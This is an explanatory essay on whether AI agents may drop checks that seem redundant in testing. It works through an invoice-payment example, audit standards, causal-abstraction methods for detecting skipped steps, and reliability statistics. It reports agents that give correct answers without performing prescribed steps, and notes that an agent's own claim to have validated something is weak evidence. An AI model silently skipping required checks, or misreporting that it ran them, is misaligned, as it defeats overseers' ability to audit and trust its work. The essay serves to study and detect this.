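# Whether an AI system may skip checks that look redundant in testing

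## What makes a check look redundant, and why procedures keep such checks

A check is a step in a procedure that inspects a case and can stop it or change what happens next. For example, a pharmacist compares the label with the prescription before handing over the bag, and a bank compares a payee's name with an account number. Companies now give procedures that include checks to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. Every step takes time and money, so developers look for steps to cut, and checks are natural candidates because they change nothing in most cases. But a check can change nothing in testing either because it isn't useful anywhere or because the test doesn't include the cases it exists for.

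### A procedure for paying invoices

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers and checks the bank details for each payment twice. When an invoice arrives, the agent reads the amount and bank account number and finds the matching order. For the first check, it compares the account number with the one in the company's supplier record. The invoice then waits, perhaps for thirty days, until it is approved and due. Just before releasing the money, the agent makes the second check, comparing the supplier record with the payment order it is about to send. If either check finds a mismatch, the agent holds the payment and passes the case to a person.

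The example is invented, but companies do receive such advice. The consultancy KPMG (2025) recommended that they validate a business partner's details when entering them in the system, check the account holder again when an invoice arrives, and consider having an outside provider compare all the records before payment.

The developers test the agent on 1,000 past invoices. They know the right outcome for each (pay this amount to this account, or hold), and the agent's score is the share it gets right. All 1,000 invoices have correct bank details, which don't change between arrival and payment, so every invoice passes the second check. A version of the agent that omits this check produces the same outcomes, gets the same score, and costs less to run.

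A check fires when it finds a problem and stops or changes the case. The test distribution is the set of cases used for evaluation, including how often each kind occurs. A check is redundant on a distribution if removing it changes no output on cases drawn from that distribution. Output here means the payment or the hold. If it also included the log entry for the second validation, removing the second check would change every output in the set. So the second check is redundant on these 1,000 invoices, but the score does not establish that it will be redundant on next year's.

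### Never-firing and overlapping checks

A check that never fires passes every case in the test distribution, as both checks do here. A developer who looked only at the score could delete both and let the agent pay whatever account number an invoice shows.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 1,000 test invoices carry a wrong account number. The first check stops all 20. If the developer removes it, the second check stops the same 20 a month later. Each is now an overlapping check, meaning that it fires on test cases, but only on those that another check also stops. Either one is redundant on this distribution as long as the other stays. If the developer removes both, the agent sends 20 payments to the wrong accounts. A developer who tests deletions one at a time, and then makes every deletion that left the score unchanged, will remove both checks without having tested the resulting agent.

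An overlapping check and a never-firing check can leave identical logs. When both checks run in their usual order, the first diverts the 20 bad invoices before they reach the second, so the second logs 980 passes and no catches, just as a never-firing check would. To tell which kind it is, an evaluator has to run the second check alone on all 1,000 invoices. This is worth doing because 20 catches would be evidence that the check works. If it never fires, there is no such evidence, since a broken version that approved everything would produce the same log.

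### What the second check is for

Companies keep checks like this one to guard against rare inputs, adversaries and upstream errors, any of which can make the invoice procedure go wrong.

Suppose a supplier switches banks and closes its old account while its invoice is waiting for the due date, and a clerk enters the new account number in the supplier record. The invoice still shows the old number, which was correct when the first check passed it. The second check finds that the payment order no longer matches the record and holds the payment. If this happens on one invoice in 5,000, most test sets of 1,000 invoices will not include an example. Developers can write a test case by hand once somebody has thought of the problem, but they can't do this for problems nobody has thought of.

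Test data also lacks adversaries, because they choose their cases after studying the procedure. A fraudster with access to the company's payment software can wait until an invoice has passed the first check, then change the account number in the payment order but keep the supplier's name. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, describes this substitution as a fraud that verification just before payment gives the payer a chance to stop. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3 billion. In this type of fraud, criminals use hijacked or imitated email accounts to divert payments. The total covers many schemes, so it indicates the size of the threat, not how much a second check would save.

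Suppliers change banks at the same rate whether or not the agent runs its second check, but fraudsters respond to what the agent does. If they learn that the company looks at bank details only on arrival, they can time their attacks for the weeks afterward. A record of few or no attacks while the check was running is therefore weak evidence about how often attacks would come without it.

An upstream error is a mistake by an earlier step, tool or data source that a later step relies on. Suppose the tool that turns scanned invoices into text reads a 3 as an 8 in an account number. The first check would normally catch the wrong digit, but the supplier database is down, and the agent treats the empty reply as a match. The invoice moves on, marked as passed. A month later the second check repeats the query, gets a real answer and holds the payment. An agent that skipped the second check because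 the first had already covered it would be relying on a validation that never took place. Tests can easily leave out such failures. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested agents on SOP-Bench, a collection of business procedures in which the tools return precomputed replies, so a database outage occurs only if somebody has written one in.

### Defence in depth

In engineering, defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that one can fail without harm following. The idea entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). According to *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, designers began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment, then added successive levels of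 protection for the barriers themselves. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) traces the present five-level scheme to a 1988 report by the same group. The levels run from preventing abnormal operation to emergency response outside the plant, and when one fails, the next takes over.

Two conditions in the IAEA report are relevant to the invoice procedure. One is that the levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not disable the next. The second check only partly meets this condition because both checks use the same supplier record. If a fraudster alters that record before the invoice arrives, the false number will pass both. The other condition is that having several safeguards does not justify continuing to operate without one of them. For invoices, that would rule out dropping the second check merely because the first exists. A company may reasonably ask whether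 a rule written for reactors suits its accounts department, where the worst outcome is lost money.

### What a check costs

A check takes computation and time, and it can also spoil a correct result. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning What to Skip* that when several language models divide a task, a model assigned to verify an answer may repair it, leave it unchanged or damage it. A faulty checking tool does such damage more regularly. Schabert and Peters excluded one SOP-Bench procedure, for inspecting warehouse packages, because of a bug in its barcode-validation tool. The bug made faithful execution give the wrong result in 41 per cent of cases, so an agent that skipped the check would have done better on that procedure.

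Then there are false alarms, and here payments law offers some numbers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), a payer's bank must compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. Banks in the euro area had to comply by 9 October 2025. ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg’s financial sector* (2025), an early report from the country's bankers' association, gives these results:

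| Result of the comparison | Share of transfers |
|---|---|
| Match | 60% |
| Close match | 19% |
| No match | 14% |
| Verification not possible | 7% |

Two in five transfers thus did not produce a clean match. ABBL attributes the figures largely to how accurately customers had recorded their payees, and the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* mentions typing errors, trade names, shared accounts and the lack of a common standard for matching names. The 14 per cent should therefore not be read as attempted fraud. The Luxembourg figures also date from the first two weeks, before customers had much time to correct their payee lists. Still, somebody has to deal with each warning, and people who see many harmless ones may stop reading them.

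There is also some evidence that the check helps, though it is weak because it rests on people's own impressions. Latvijas Banka cites a February 2026 survey in which 68 per cent of Latvia's population had noticed the new check, and half of those said it had helped to prevent incorrect transfers. But a warning shows only that a name and an account number don't match, not that the money would have gone to the wrong place.

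In the same regulation, legislators also removed a check. Many banks had been screening the payer and payee of every transfer against lists of people whose assets the EU has frozen. Most of the transfers they flagged involved nobody on the lists. An instant transfer has to reach the payee within ten seconds, which leaves no time to investigate, so banks rejected the flagged ones. The EU now forbids this screening during an instant transfer. Each bank must instead screen all its own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any new listing. Since the payer and the payee are each a customer of some bank, the daily screening is meant to cover the same people.

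The legislators who removed that check reasoned differently from the invoice developers. The check fired constantly, and mostly in error, so they did not start from a clean record. They asked what the check was for and which other check would serve that purpose. They also dealt with the gap that a daily schedule leaves when a person joins the list in the middle of the day.

A company could similarly argue that its agent need not validate the names and numbers on invoices again, because the bank now compares them before payment. That might be sound, but only if the company has not opted out of the bank's comparison, which the regulation lets business customers do when they submit payments in batches.

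Supporters of the second check can grant all these costs and still object that the 1,000 invoices are the wrong test of its value, because the company pays for a backup to catch cases that the test set lacks. Critics reply that the same argument would support a third validation and a fourth, since no finite test set can rule out every case that another check might be meant to catch. The two sides disagree partly about facts: how often such cases come up, how much a missed one costs, and whether the second check would catch it.

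### Documented procedures and auditors

So far we have valued a check for the payments it stops, but some organisations also need to know that the check took place. A documented procedure, or standard operating procedure (SOP), is the written steps that an organisation claims its staff or systems follow. Schabert and Peters argue that organisations need to predict how a process will run, know which process actually ran, and inspect it step by step. A correct outcome provides none of this. Agents sometimes reach correct answers without carrying out the prescribed steps, and the final answer does not show the omission. These ungrounded answers made up 31 to 49 per cent of each model's correct answers on one business-verification task, when the whole procedure was in the prompt.

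Under *AS 2201*, a standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of listed companies, an auditor examines a company's internal controls as well as its accounts. The auditor considers whether a control could prevent or detect significant errors or fraud if operated as prescribed, and separately whether people operate it that way. If an agent silently drops the second check on payments, the control's design is unchanged on paper, but the control no longer operates. A year of correct payments does not make up for this, because the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error in the accounts, not on whether one has occurred.

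The PCAOB standard also ranks the evidence that a control worked, from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing the work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking people is not enough by itself. An agent's own statement that it validated the bank details presumably belongs in that weakest category, while a database log showing the query and the reply is closer to a document an auditor can inspect.

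None of this means that every written step must run on every case. A control can count as effective despite some deviations, and another control can make up for a missing one if it is precise enough to catch errors that matter. Auditors need not test redundant controls "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". An auditor who is satisfied with the first check may therefore ignore the second if it is left over from an older payment system. If the company added the second check as a backup, redundancy is the objective and the exemption does not apply. The 1,000 test invoices do not show why the second check is there.

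## Formal argument: equivalent on which inputs, and what a causal model can reveal

In testing, an agent that skips the second check on bank details makes the same decisions about which invoices to pay and which to hold as an agent that runs it. Whether the two follow the same procedure depends on what "the same" means. It could mean the same outputs on the test distribution, the same outputs on every input the procedure allows, the same outputs even when an input is hostile or another step has failed, or the same steps. Each standard has a good argument behind it, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

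### Four standards of equivalence

Comparing outputs on the test distribution takes the least work, because evaluators need no access to the system's internals and no theory about what might go wrong. If the test cases come from the company's real work, a version that matches on all 1,000 will probably match on most of next month's invoices too, and suppliers see only the payments. But the agent with both checks deleted also counts as equivalent if all 1,000 test invoices are valid.

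If a deletion must leave the outputs unchanged on every admissible input, the verdict doesn't depend on which inputs were tested. A developer can sometimes prove that a deletion meets this requirement. If one step rejects invoices above €5,000 and a later step rejects invoices above €10,000, no invoice that passes the first can trigger the second, so the second can be deleted. But such a proof holds only if every step works. Suppose neither the invoice nor the supplier record changes before the due date. Then both bank-details checks make the same comparison, the second is redundant on every input, and deleting it counts as faithful. But the company may have added the second check in case the database is down during the first. The result also depends on what counts as an input. If the supplier record on the due date is a separate input, a supplier's change of bank is an admissible case, and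 the deletion no longer meets the requirement.

One can therefore extend the comparison to attacks and malfunctions. The two versions must still agree when a fraudster has altered the payment order, or when the first check has wrongly returned a pass. This is the most direct test of a backup, which is useful only in such situations. But somebody has to decide which failures to include, because without a limit no check could ever be removed. For example, an agent might compare the same two numbers in memory twice within a millisecond. A hardware fault could corrupt the first comparison and spare the second, so deleting the duplicate would change the output in that case, but few accounts departments would think the duplicate worth keeping.

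Comparing steps avoids the need to list failures in advance. It also gives auditors the evidence that the PCAOB standard asks for, namely that a control operated as prescribed. But it rules out harmless changes, such as reading the amount before the account number when the written procedure has them the other way round. And it can let an empty performance through. An agent that calls the validation tool, receives the reply "mismatch" and pays anyway has carried out the step, at least as far as a list of tool calls shows. (Even a complete log of past runs cannot prove that skipping a check is safe.)

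Of the four kinds of equivalence, agreement under a stated list of attacks and failures seems the most suitable for a check meant as a backup. Where an auditor must see that the control operated, it seems best to require the same steps as well. To apply this standard, an evaluator needs to find out what a system would do if a check had come out differently.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

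*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of the others. Besides the invoice itself, the invoice procedure needs only three variables. C1 and C2 are the results of the first and second checks, each pass or fail, and Y is the output, pay or hold. The documented procedure has the mechanism Y = C1 AND C2, so it pays if both checks pass and otherwise holds. The shortcut, an agent that skips the second check, has the mechanism Y = C1.

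An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind fixes a variable at a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the rest of the model run. If an evaluator sets C2 to "fail" on a valid invoice, the documented procedure holds the payment, but the shortcut still pays.

An interchange intervention sets an internal variable to the value it had in another run. The evaluator runs the system on one input, the source, and records the variable's value. They then run the system on a second input, the base, with the variable fixed at that value, and read the output. To find out whether the system follows a documented procedure, they make the same swap in the causal model on paper and in the system, and check whether the outputs agree.

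This requires an alignment, a statement of which part of the system corresponds to which variable. In an agent that uses software tools, the part may be the supplier database's reply, which an evaluator can edit before the agent reads it. If a neural network makes the comparison internally, the part is a pattern of activity across many artificial neurons, and finding it takes research.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the system and the causal model give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) computes it over every pair of base and source. With 1,000 invoices and one variable to swap, that makes a million pairs. Ordinary testing covers only the 1,000 pairs in which an invoice is its own source, so the swap changes nothing.

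### Ten invalid invoices in a thousand

Let 10 of the 1,000 test invoices, or 1 per cent, carry a wrong account number, and let both checks catch all 10. C1 and C2 then agree on every test case. The documented procedure and the shortcut both pay 990 invoices and hold 10, so a comparison of outputs cannot tell them apart. Now the evaluator swaps C2:

| Base invoice | Source of C2 | Share of pairs | Documented procedure | Shortcut |
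|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | 98.01% | Pay | Pay |
| Valid | Invalid | 0.99% | Hold | Pay |
| Invalid | Valid | 0.99% | Hold | Hold |
| Invalid | Invalid | 0.01% | Hold | Hold |

The outputs differ only when the base is valid and the source is invalid. That happens in 990 × 10 = 9,900 of the million pairs, so the shortcut scores 99.01 per cent. An evaluator who drew 100 pairs at random would have a 37 per cent chance of drawing none that separates the two systems. If a fraction p of the test invoices is invalid, the outputs differ on a share p(1 − p) of the pairs. This share peaks at a quarter when half the invoices are invalid, so the shortcut would still score 75 per cent.

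A score of 99 per cent is also only slightly better than the 98.01 per cent that an agent would score by paying every invoice without looking. Wu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in their experiments on a language model. When they chose the alignment at random, two of their four candidate descriptions of the model scored about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60. The higher baseline came from how often a swap changed the correct answer, not from how well the description fitted.

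The simplest remedy is to report results for the separating pairs on their own, since the shortcut gets every one of them wrong. The theory does not require an average over all pairs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of statistic open and mention earlier work that used the largest discrepancy instead. They add that for some kinds of input, safety may require a perfectly faithful description.

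Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider a network that fits one algorithm with a single exception and a slightly different algorithm exactly. On their account, the network strictly speaking implements the algorithm it fits exactly, though there may still be reasons to cite the other, for example if a larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. The invoice agent fits Y = C1 exactly. Unless something downstream catches the payments that the second check would have stopped, there is little reason to say that the agent follows the documented procedure, Y = C1 AND C2, even 99 per cent of the time.

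Swapping C1 also separates the two systems, and is often easier. The evaluator takes an invalid invoice, sets C1 to "pass" and leaves C2 alone. In the documented procedure, the second check still fires and holds the payment, whereas the shortcut pays. The evaluator doesn't have to locate C2 inside the system, which helps when the system is suspected of having no C2. Among random pairs, swaps of C1 separate the systems just as rarely as swaps of C2, but the evaluator can deliberately choose any of the ten invalid invoices. Copying C1 and C2 together from the same source would not separate the systems, because the two checks always agree on the test cases.

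### Swaps inside neural networks

Wu and colleagues tried interchange interventions on a task of similar form. They told Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer yes only if a price lay between two bounds. One method is to check whether the price is above the lower bound, check whether it is below the upper bound, and combine the results with AND. Another is to measure how far the price is from the midpoint. They wrote down four such methods, all of which give the right answer for every price, so even if Alpaca had answered perfectly, no one could have told from its answers which method it used.

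Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Interchange accuracy peaked at 0.86 for the method with two separate checks, and at 0.90 for one that keeps the lower-bound check separate and merges the upper-bound check into the final step. A method that uses distance from the midpoint reached 0.70, and one that stores the two bounds as a single interval reached 0.72. These scores are good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the bounds, but they don't show how the comparison divides into steps, because two descriptions of its method scored well. Wu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not mean that a description is the only correct one.

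A dropped check is easier to detect in the price task than in the invoice task. A price cannot be both too low and too high, so a model that dropped either check would give wrong answers on ordinary prices. The two invoice checks always fail together on the test set, so dropping one would not change the model's answers there.

Someone who insists on the same steps may find interchange accuracy too permissive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter relation. The two models must respond to interventions in matching ways, and each mechanism in the high-level model must also correspond to an arrangement of parts in the low-level system. For the invoice agent, that would mean identifying the parts that perform the second check, as well as showing that the agent behaves as if it had them. The paper leaves open how often typical examples meet this condition.

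A low score can also mislead. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a tiny network that computes AND correctly on all four possible inputs. They ran it on (false, true) but replaced the value of its first internal unit with the value from a run on (true, true). With that swap, the AND rule gave true, but the network still output false. The mismatch came from the alignment, because the network spreads each input over both of its internal units, as if the axes of a graph had been turned by 20 degrees. After the researchers reversed the rotation, the network matched the AND rule on every swap.

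An evaluator who finds a mismatch inside a network may have looked in the wrong place, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the network skipped a step. This mistake is much less likely when the check is a tool call that returns a line of text.

### When every test invoice is valid

All 1,000 invoices in the original test set were valid, so C1 and C2 are "pass" for every invoice, and every swap replaces a pass with a pass. The shortcut and the agent that pays everything both score 100 per cent, and even a million swaps would reveal no more than the 1,000 ordinary tests did.

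In the formal definitions in *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues align a system with a causal model by running inputs through both and matching the internal values that appear. An internal state that no input produces therefore has no counterpart in the causal model. For example, if no invoice ever fails a check, the alignment can't show which state of the system would mean "fail".

The evaluator must therefore bring in a value from outside the test cases, for example by editing the supplier database's reply to read "no match", or by writing an invalid invoice by hand and using it as a source. Adding that invoice to the ordinary output tests would expose the agent that pays everything, but not the shortcut, because its first check would still reject the invoice. To expose the shortcut, the evaluator has to force the first check to pass the invalid invoice and see whether anything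 else stops the payment.

### States the system may never reach

Critics can object that such a test puts the system in a state it may never be in. Even in the set with ten invalid invoices, no invoice passed the first check and failed the second, although each result occurred separately. This is a serious worry for neural networks, because an artificial mixture of internal values might produce behaviour that no real input would. Geiger and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that interchange interventions use only values that actual inputs produce, while the broader theory also allows interventions that use other values. But that restriction applies to each value singly, so a swap can still combine two values that never occur together.

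A company installs a second check because the first may pass an invoice that it should stop. If the two checks always agree in testing, the tests have left out the situation the second check is for. A change of bank, an edited payment order or a database outage can each cause that situation.

This reply depends on someone naming a plausible way for the two checks to disagree in practice. When an agent compares the same two numbers twice within a millisecond, there is hardly any way for that to happen. Forcing the two results to differ would show that the duplicate comparison can stop a payment, but not whether it ever will. The dispute is therefore about whether, and how often, the first check can pass a case that the second would stop. A causal model with only C1, C2 and Y cannot answer that, because it leaves out the banks, fraudsters and databases that could make the checks disagree. The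 evaluator can make the test more convincing by producing the disagreement through its natural cause, for instance by taking the database offline during the first check instead of overwriting the result.

### Two backups and joint interventions

A different problem arises when an evaluator has only the full procedure and wants to know whether its second check does anything. Take an invalid invoice on which both checks fire:

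| Intervention | C1 | C2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Hold |
| Set C1 to pass | Pass | Fail | Hold |
| Set C2 to pass | Fail | Pass | Hold |
| Set both to pass | Pass | Pass | Pay |

When two checks overlap, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output. To see what the second check contributes, the evaluator has to hold C1 at "pass" and vary C2. Researchers have found the same pattern in neural networks, where backup components can take over when the main ones are disabled.

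Philosophers know this problem from attempts to define a cause by what would have happened without it. In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis held that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. When two sufficient causes operate at once, the outcome depends on neither, and philosophers call it overdetermined. When one cause acts first and stops the other from acting, they call this pre-emption. The invoice procedure in its usual order is a case of pre-emption, because the first check diverts the bad invoice before the second can examine it.

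Lewis dealt with pre-emption by counting an event as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the outcome, even when the outcome does not depend on it directly. This works when the backup is no longer available by the time the later links occur. It doesn't help much with the invoices, because the second check is still to come and would catch any invoice that a failed diversion left in the queue. Lewis left symmetrical overdetermination aside, saying he had no firm opinions about it.

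In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes using causal models. Roughly, C1 is a cause of the hold if the hold depends on C1 under some suitable setting of the other variables, with further conditions to ensure that the setting alone doesn't account for the change in outcome. Setting C2 to "pass" is suitable, so C1 counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does C2. Halpern's 2015 revision allows the other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, if both checks ran and fired, the cause is the pair, and each check is only part of it. If the first check diverted the invoice and the second never ran, the first is a cause, because the hold depends on it when the second is held at "did not run".

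These definitions assign causal credit differently, but they share a point that is useful to an evaluator. When there is a backup, changing one variable and letting everything else respond is not enough to show whether that variable is a cause.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten pass-or-fail checks have 1,024 possible combinations of results. But if the procedure pays only when all ten pass, the evaluator can force nine to pass, and the output then depends only on the tenth. Ten tests of this kind, one for each check, show whether each can stop a payment by itself, but not whether a single fault, such as a corrupted supplier record, would disable several checks at once.

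### Inputs on which a shortcut looks right

An average score also doesn't show where the mismatches are. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the subsets of inputs on which a proposed description of a network holds. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly and choose a part of the network that might carry the variable of interest. They link two inputs if swapping that part's activations between them, in both directions, gives the outputs that the description predicts. Then they search for large groups in which nearly every pair is linked. Finally, they train a classifier to assign new inputs to the groups, to check that the division isn't an accident of the sample.

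One of their tasks has much the same structure as the invoice shortcut. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to compute (A AND B) OR C, where each letter stands for a simple comparison that is true half the time. The model got 99.7 per cent of test cases right. At one location inside it, 78 per cent of swaps behaved as if that location carried the final answer. The grouping showed that A AND B is false for most of the inputs on which the swaps worked. When A AND B is false, the answer is just C, so a part of the network that tracks only C appears to carry the whole answer. In the same way, Y = C1 AND C2 reduces to Y = C1 as long as the second check passes.

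Li and colleagues repeated the analysis and recovered A AND B as a separate step. They concluded that the network computes (A AND B) OR C rather than (A OR C) AND (B OR C), which has the same output on every input. The difference can matter when something fails. Suppose A is false and B and C are true, so both formulas give true. A program that uses (A AND B) OR C reads C once, so misreading it makes the answer wrong. A program that uses the other formula reads C twice, and its answer is still right if it misreads C only the second time.

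The method also worked on larger models that Li and colleagues had not trained. They tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves an item from a list of ten groups by the group's position. This description held for the first three groups and the last one, but failed for those in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, they examined an alignment meant to isolate the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3 per cent of swaps matched overall, but about 98 per cent matched among English-speaking cities, and about as many among Spanish-speaking ones.

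For the shortcut and the 1,000 invoices, the grouping should in principle put the 990 valid invoices in one group and the 10 invalid ones in another, because swaps within either group match and some swaps between them do not. In practice, Li and colleagues accept a group once 98 per cent of its pairs have links, so that a few stray failures do not break up an otherwise coherent group. Of the 499,500 pairs of invoices, 9,900 combine a valid invoice with an invalid one. The other 98.02 per cent have links, which is just enough for all 1,000 invoices to count as a single group, on which the shortcut would appear to follow the documented procedure. A stricter threshold or a test set with more invalid invoices would separate the two groups. Li and colleagues also caution that most of their experiments concern descriptions with a single variable, whereas a check and its backup need at least two.

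## Probability: what a clean test record says, and how much a second check adds

A causal model can show that the second check on bank details could stop a payment, but not how often it will be needed. The 1,000 clean test invoices put only a loose upper limit on that frequency. The second check is also worth less than the frequency suggests if it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### What 1,000 clean invoices rule out

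Let p be the share of all invoices with a problem that the first check lets through. If the test invoices are independent draws from the company's ordinary work, the chance that none of n invoices has such a problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so the upper bound on p is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

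By the rule of three, if n independent cases contain no event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the event's frequency is about 3/n. For 1,000 clean invoices, the bound is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 invoices in a million. If the true frequency were higher than that, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true frequency is below the bound.

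For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, therefore call for about 4,600 demands without a failure before anyone claims 99 per cent confidence that a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency.

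Suppose the second check is needed once in 10,000 invoices. The chance that a test set of 1,000 contains no such case is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. About nine in ten companies that ran this test would see the check do nothing, yet a company paying 100,000 invoices a year would need it about ten times in that year. The developers would have to test about 30,000 invoices to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case.

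The calculation also assumes that the invoices are independent. Suppose the 1,000 come from 50 suppliers, 20 from each, and that the problem affects either all of a supplier's invoices or none. The developers then have 50 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to about 6 per cent of suppliers.

Even a very long clean record shows only that the check was seldom needed, not that it works. In the version of the example with 20 invalid invoices, a second check that catches all 20 when run alone may still miss up to 14 per cent of such errors.

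### Comparing the benefit with the cost

A company can accept that the check will sometimes be needed and still decide that it costs too much. The average benefit per invoice is how often a problem reaches the second check, times the chance that only this check catches it, times the harm it would do. The average cost per invoice is the cost of running the check, plus the cost of false alarms and of correct payments that the check spoils.

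To see how this works out, suppose that problems reach the second check once in 10,000 invoices, and that half of them would come to light later anyway, for example through the bank's own comparison of name and number. The second check then prevents a loss on one invoice in 20,000. The other figures here are also invented:

| Item | How often | Amount each time | Average per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
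| Loss that only this check prevents | 1 in 20,000 | €20,000 | €1.00 |
| Running the check | Every invoice | €0.02 | €0.02 |
| False alarm | 1 in 100 | €10 | €0.10 |
| Correct payment spoiled | 1 in 10,000 | €100 | €0.01 |

The check is expected to save €1.00 per invoice and costs €0.13, so the company should keep it. It would break even if problems reached it on only 13 invoices in a million. The test of 1,000 invoices can't show whether the true frequency is above that point, because its upper bound is 3,000 in a million. At that frequency, the check would be worth €30 per invoice. The developers would need about 230,000 clean invoices to lower the bound to 13 in a million.

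The answer depends more on false alarms than on computing costs. In the first weeks of the European scheme, 14 per cent of Luxembourg transfers came back as "no match". False alarms at that rate would cost €1.40 per invoice, which is more than the benefit. The company might then do better to make the check more precise than to remove it.

Averaging also gives one loss of €2 million the same weight as a hundred losses of €20,000. A company that would go bankrupt from the single large loss has reason to pay more for the check than the average alone would justify. If auditors rely on the check, skipping it has a cost even in years when no payment goes wrong.

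### When the measured frequency is the wrong number

The rule of three applies only if future invoices come from the same source as the test invoices. Littlewood and colleagues likewise say that a software reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to convert it for another.

This assumption fails for fraud because an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the checks together miss one error in 10,000. Accidental errors will get through at about that rate, but an attacker who finds one input that passes every check can use it repeatedly. So for fraud, the measured miss rate is less useful than an estimate of how much work it takes to find such an input and how much money an attacker could move before anyone noticed.

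A component earlier in the process can also get worse. Suppose the tool that reads scanned invoices causes an error that gets past the first check once in 10,000 invoices. After an update from its supplier, the tool often misreads one common typeface, and the rate rises to once in 200. The company now has 500 of these errors a year instead of ten, and the old test results don't reflect the change. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that their calculations assume a constant chance of failure per input, and that a changing chance would require even more testing.

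The second check would have started firing soon after the update. A company that had removed it would have lost both this warning and the protection.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

How much a second check adds depends on how well it catches the errors that the first check missed, which may be harder to catch than errors in general. Suppose each check misses 1 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, the second check also misses 1 per cent of what the first let through, and together they miss 0.01 per cent of all errors.

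But if a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, 0.1 per cent of all errors pass both checks for that reason. Each check's other misses, 0.9 per cent of all errors, coincide only by chance, which adds about 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the figure for independent checks.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that pass both checks, per million | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
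|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% |
| A tenth | 1,080 | 89% |
| Half | 5,025 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 0% |

In the second row, the shared cause lets 1,000 errors per million through both checks. Perfecting the rest of the second check wouldn't stop them, and neither would adding a third check with the same weakness.

When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The two identical guidance units on the Ariane 501 rocket failed this way. Both invoice checks could too, because they rely on the same supplier record. If the same language model runs both, it may also misread the same awkward invoice twice. A US nuclear regulatory staff position, reproduced by National Academies Press, treats software design errors as a credible source of such failures. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the position requires a different means of performing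 that function or an equivalent one, with documented reasons to think the same failure is unlikely to affect it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

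Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases, a different set for each program. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program.

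Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The failures that particular programs share are more informative for anyone choosing a backup. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Program 20, from Irvine, was right on 99.9 per cent of cases overall but failed on all 323 of those. Program 22 was the least reliable, with ten times as many failures as program 20, but it got 287 of the 323 right. Program 22 would therefore have been a far more useful backup for program 8 than program 20, despite its worse test record.

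Some of the common failures came from the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, several students checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Other faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them.

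Majority voting still helped a lot, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average. Systems of three programs with a majority vote failed about 40 times in a million on average, compared with about one in a million if failures had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues note, however, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

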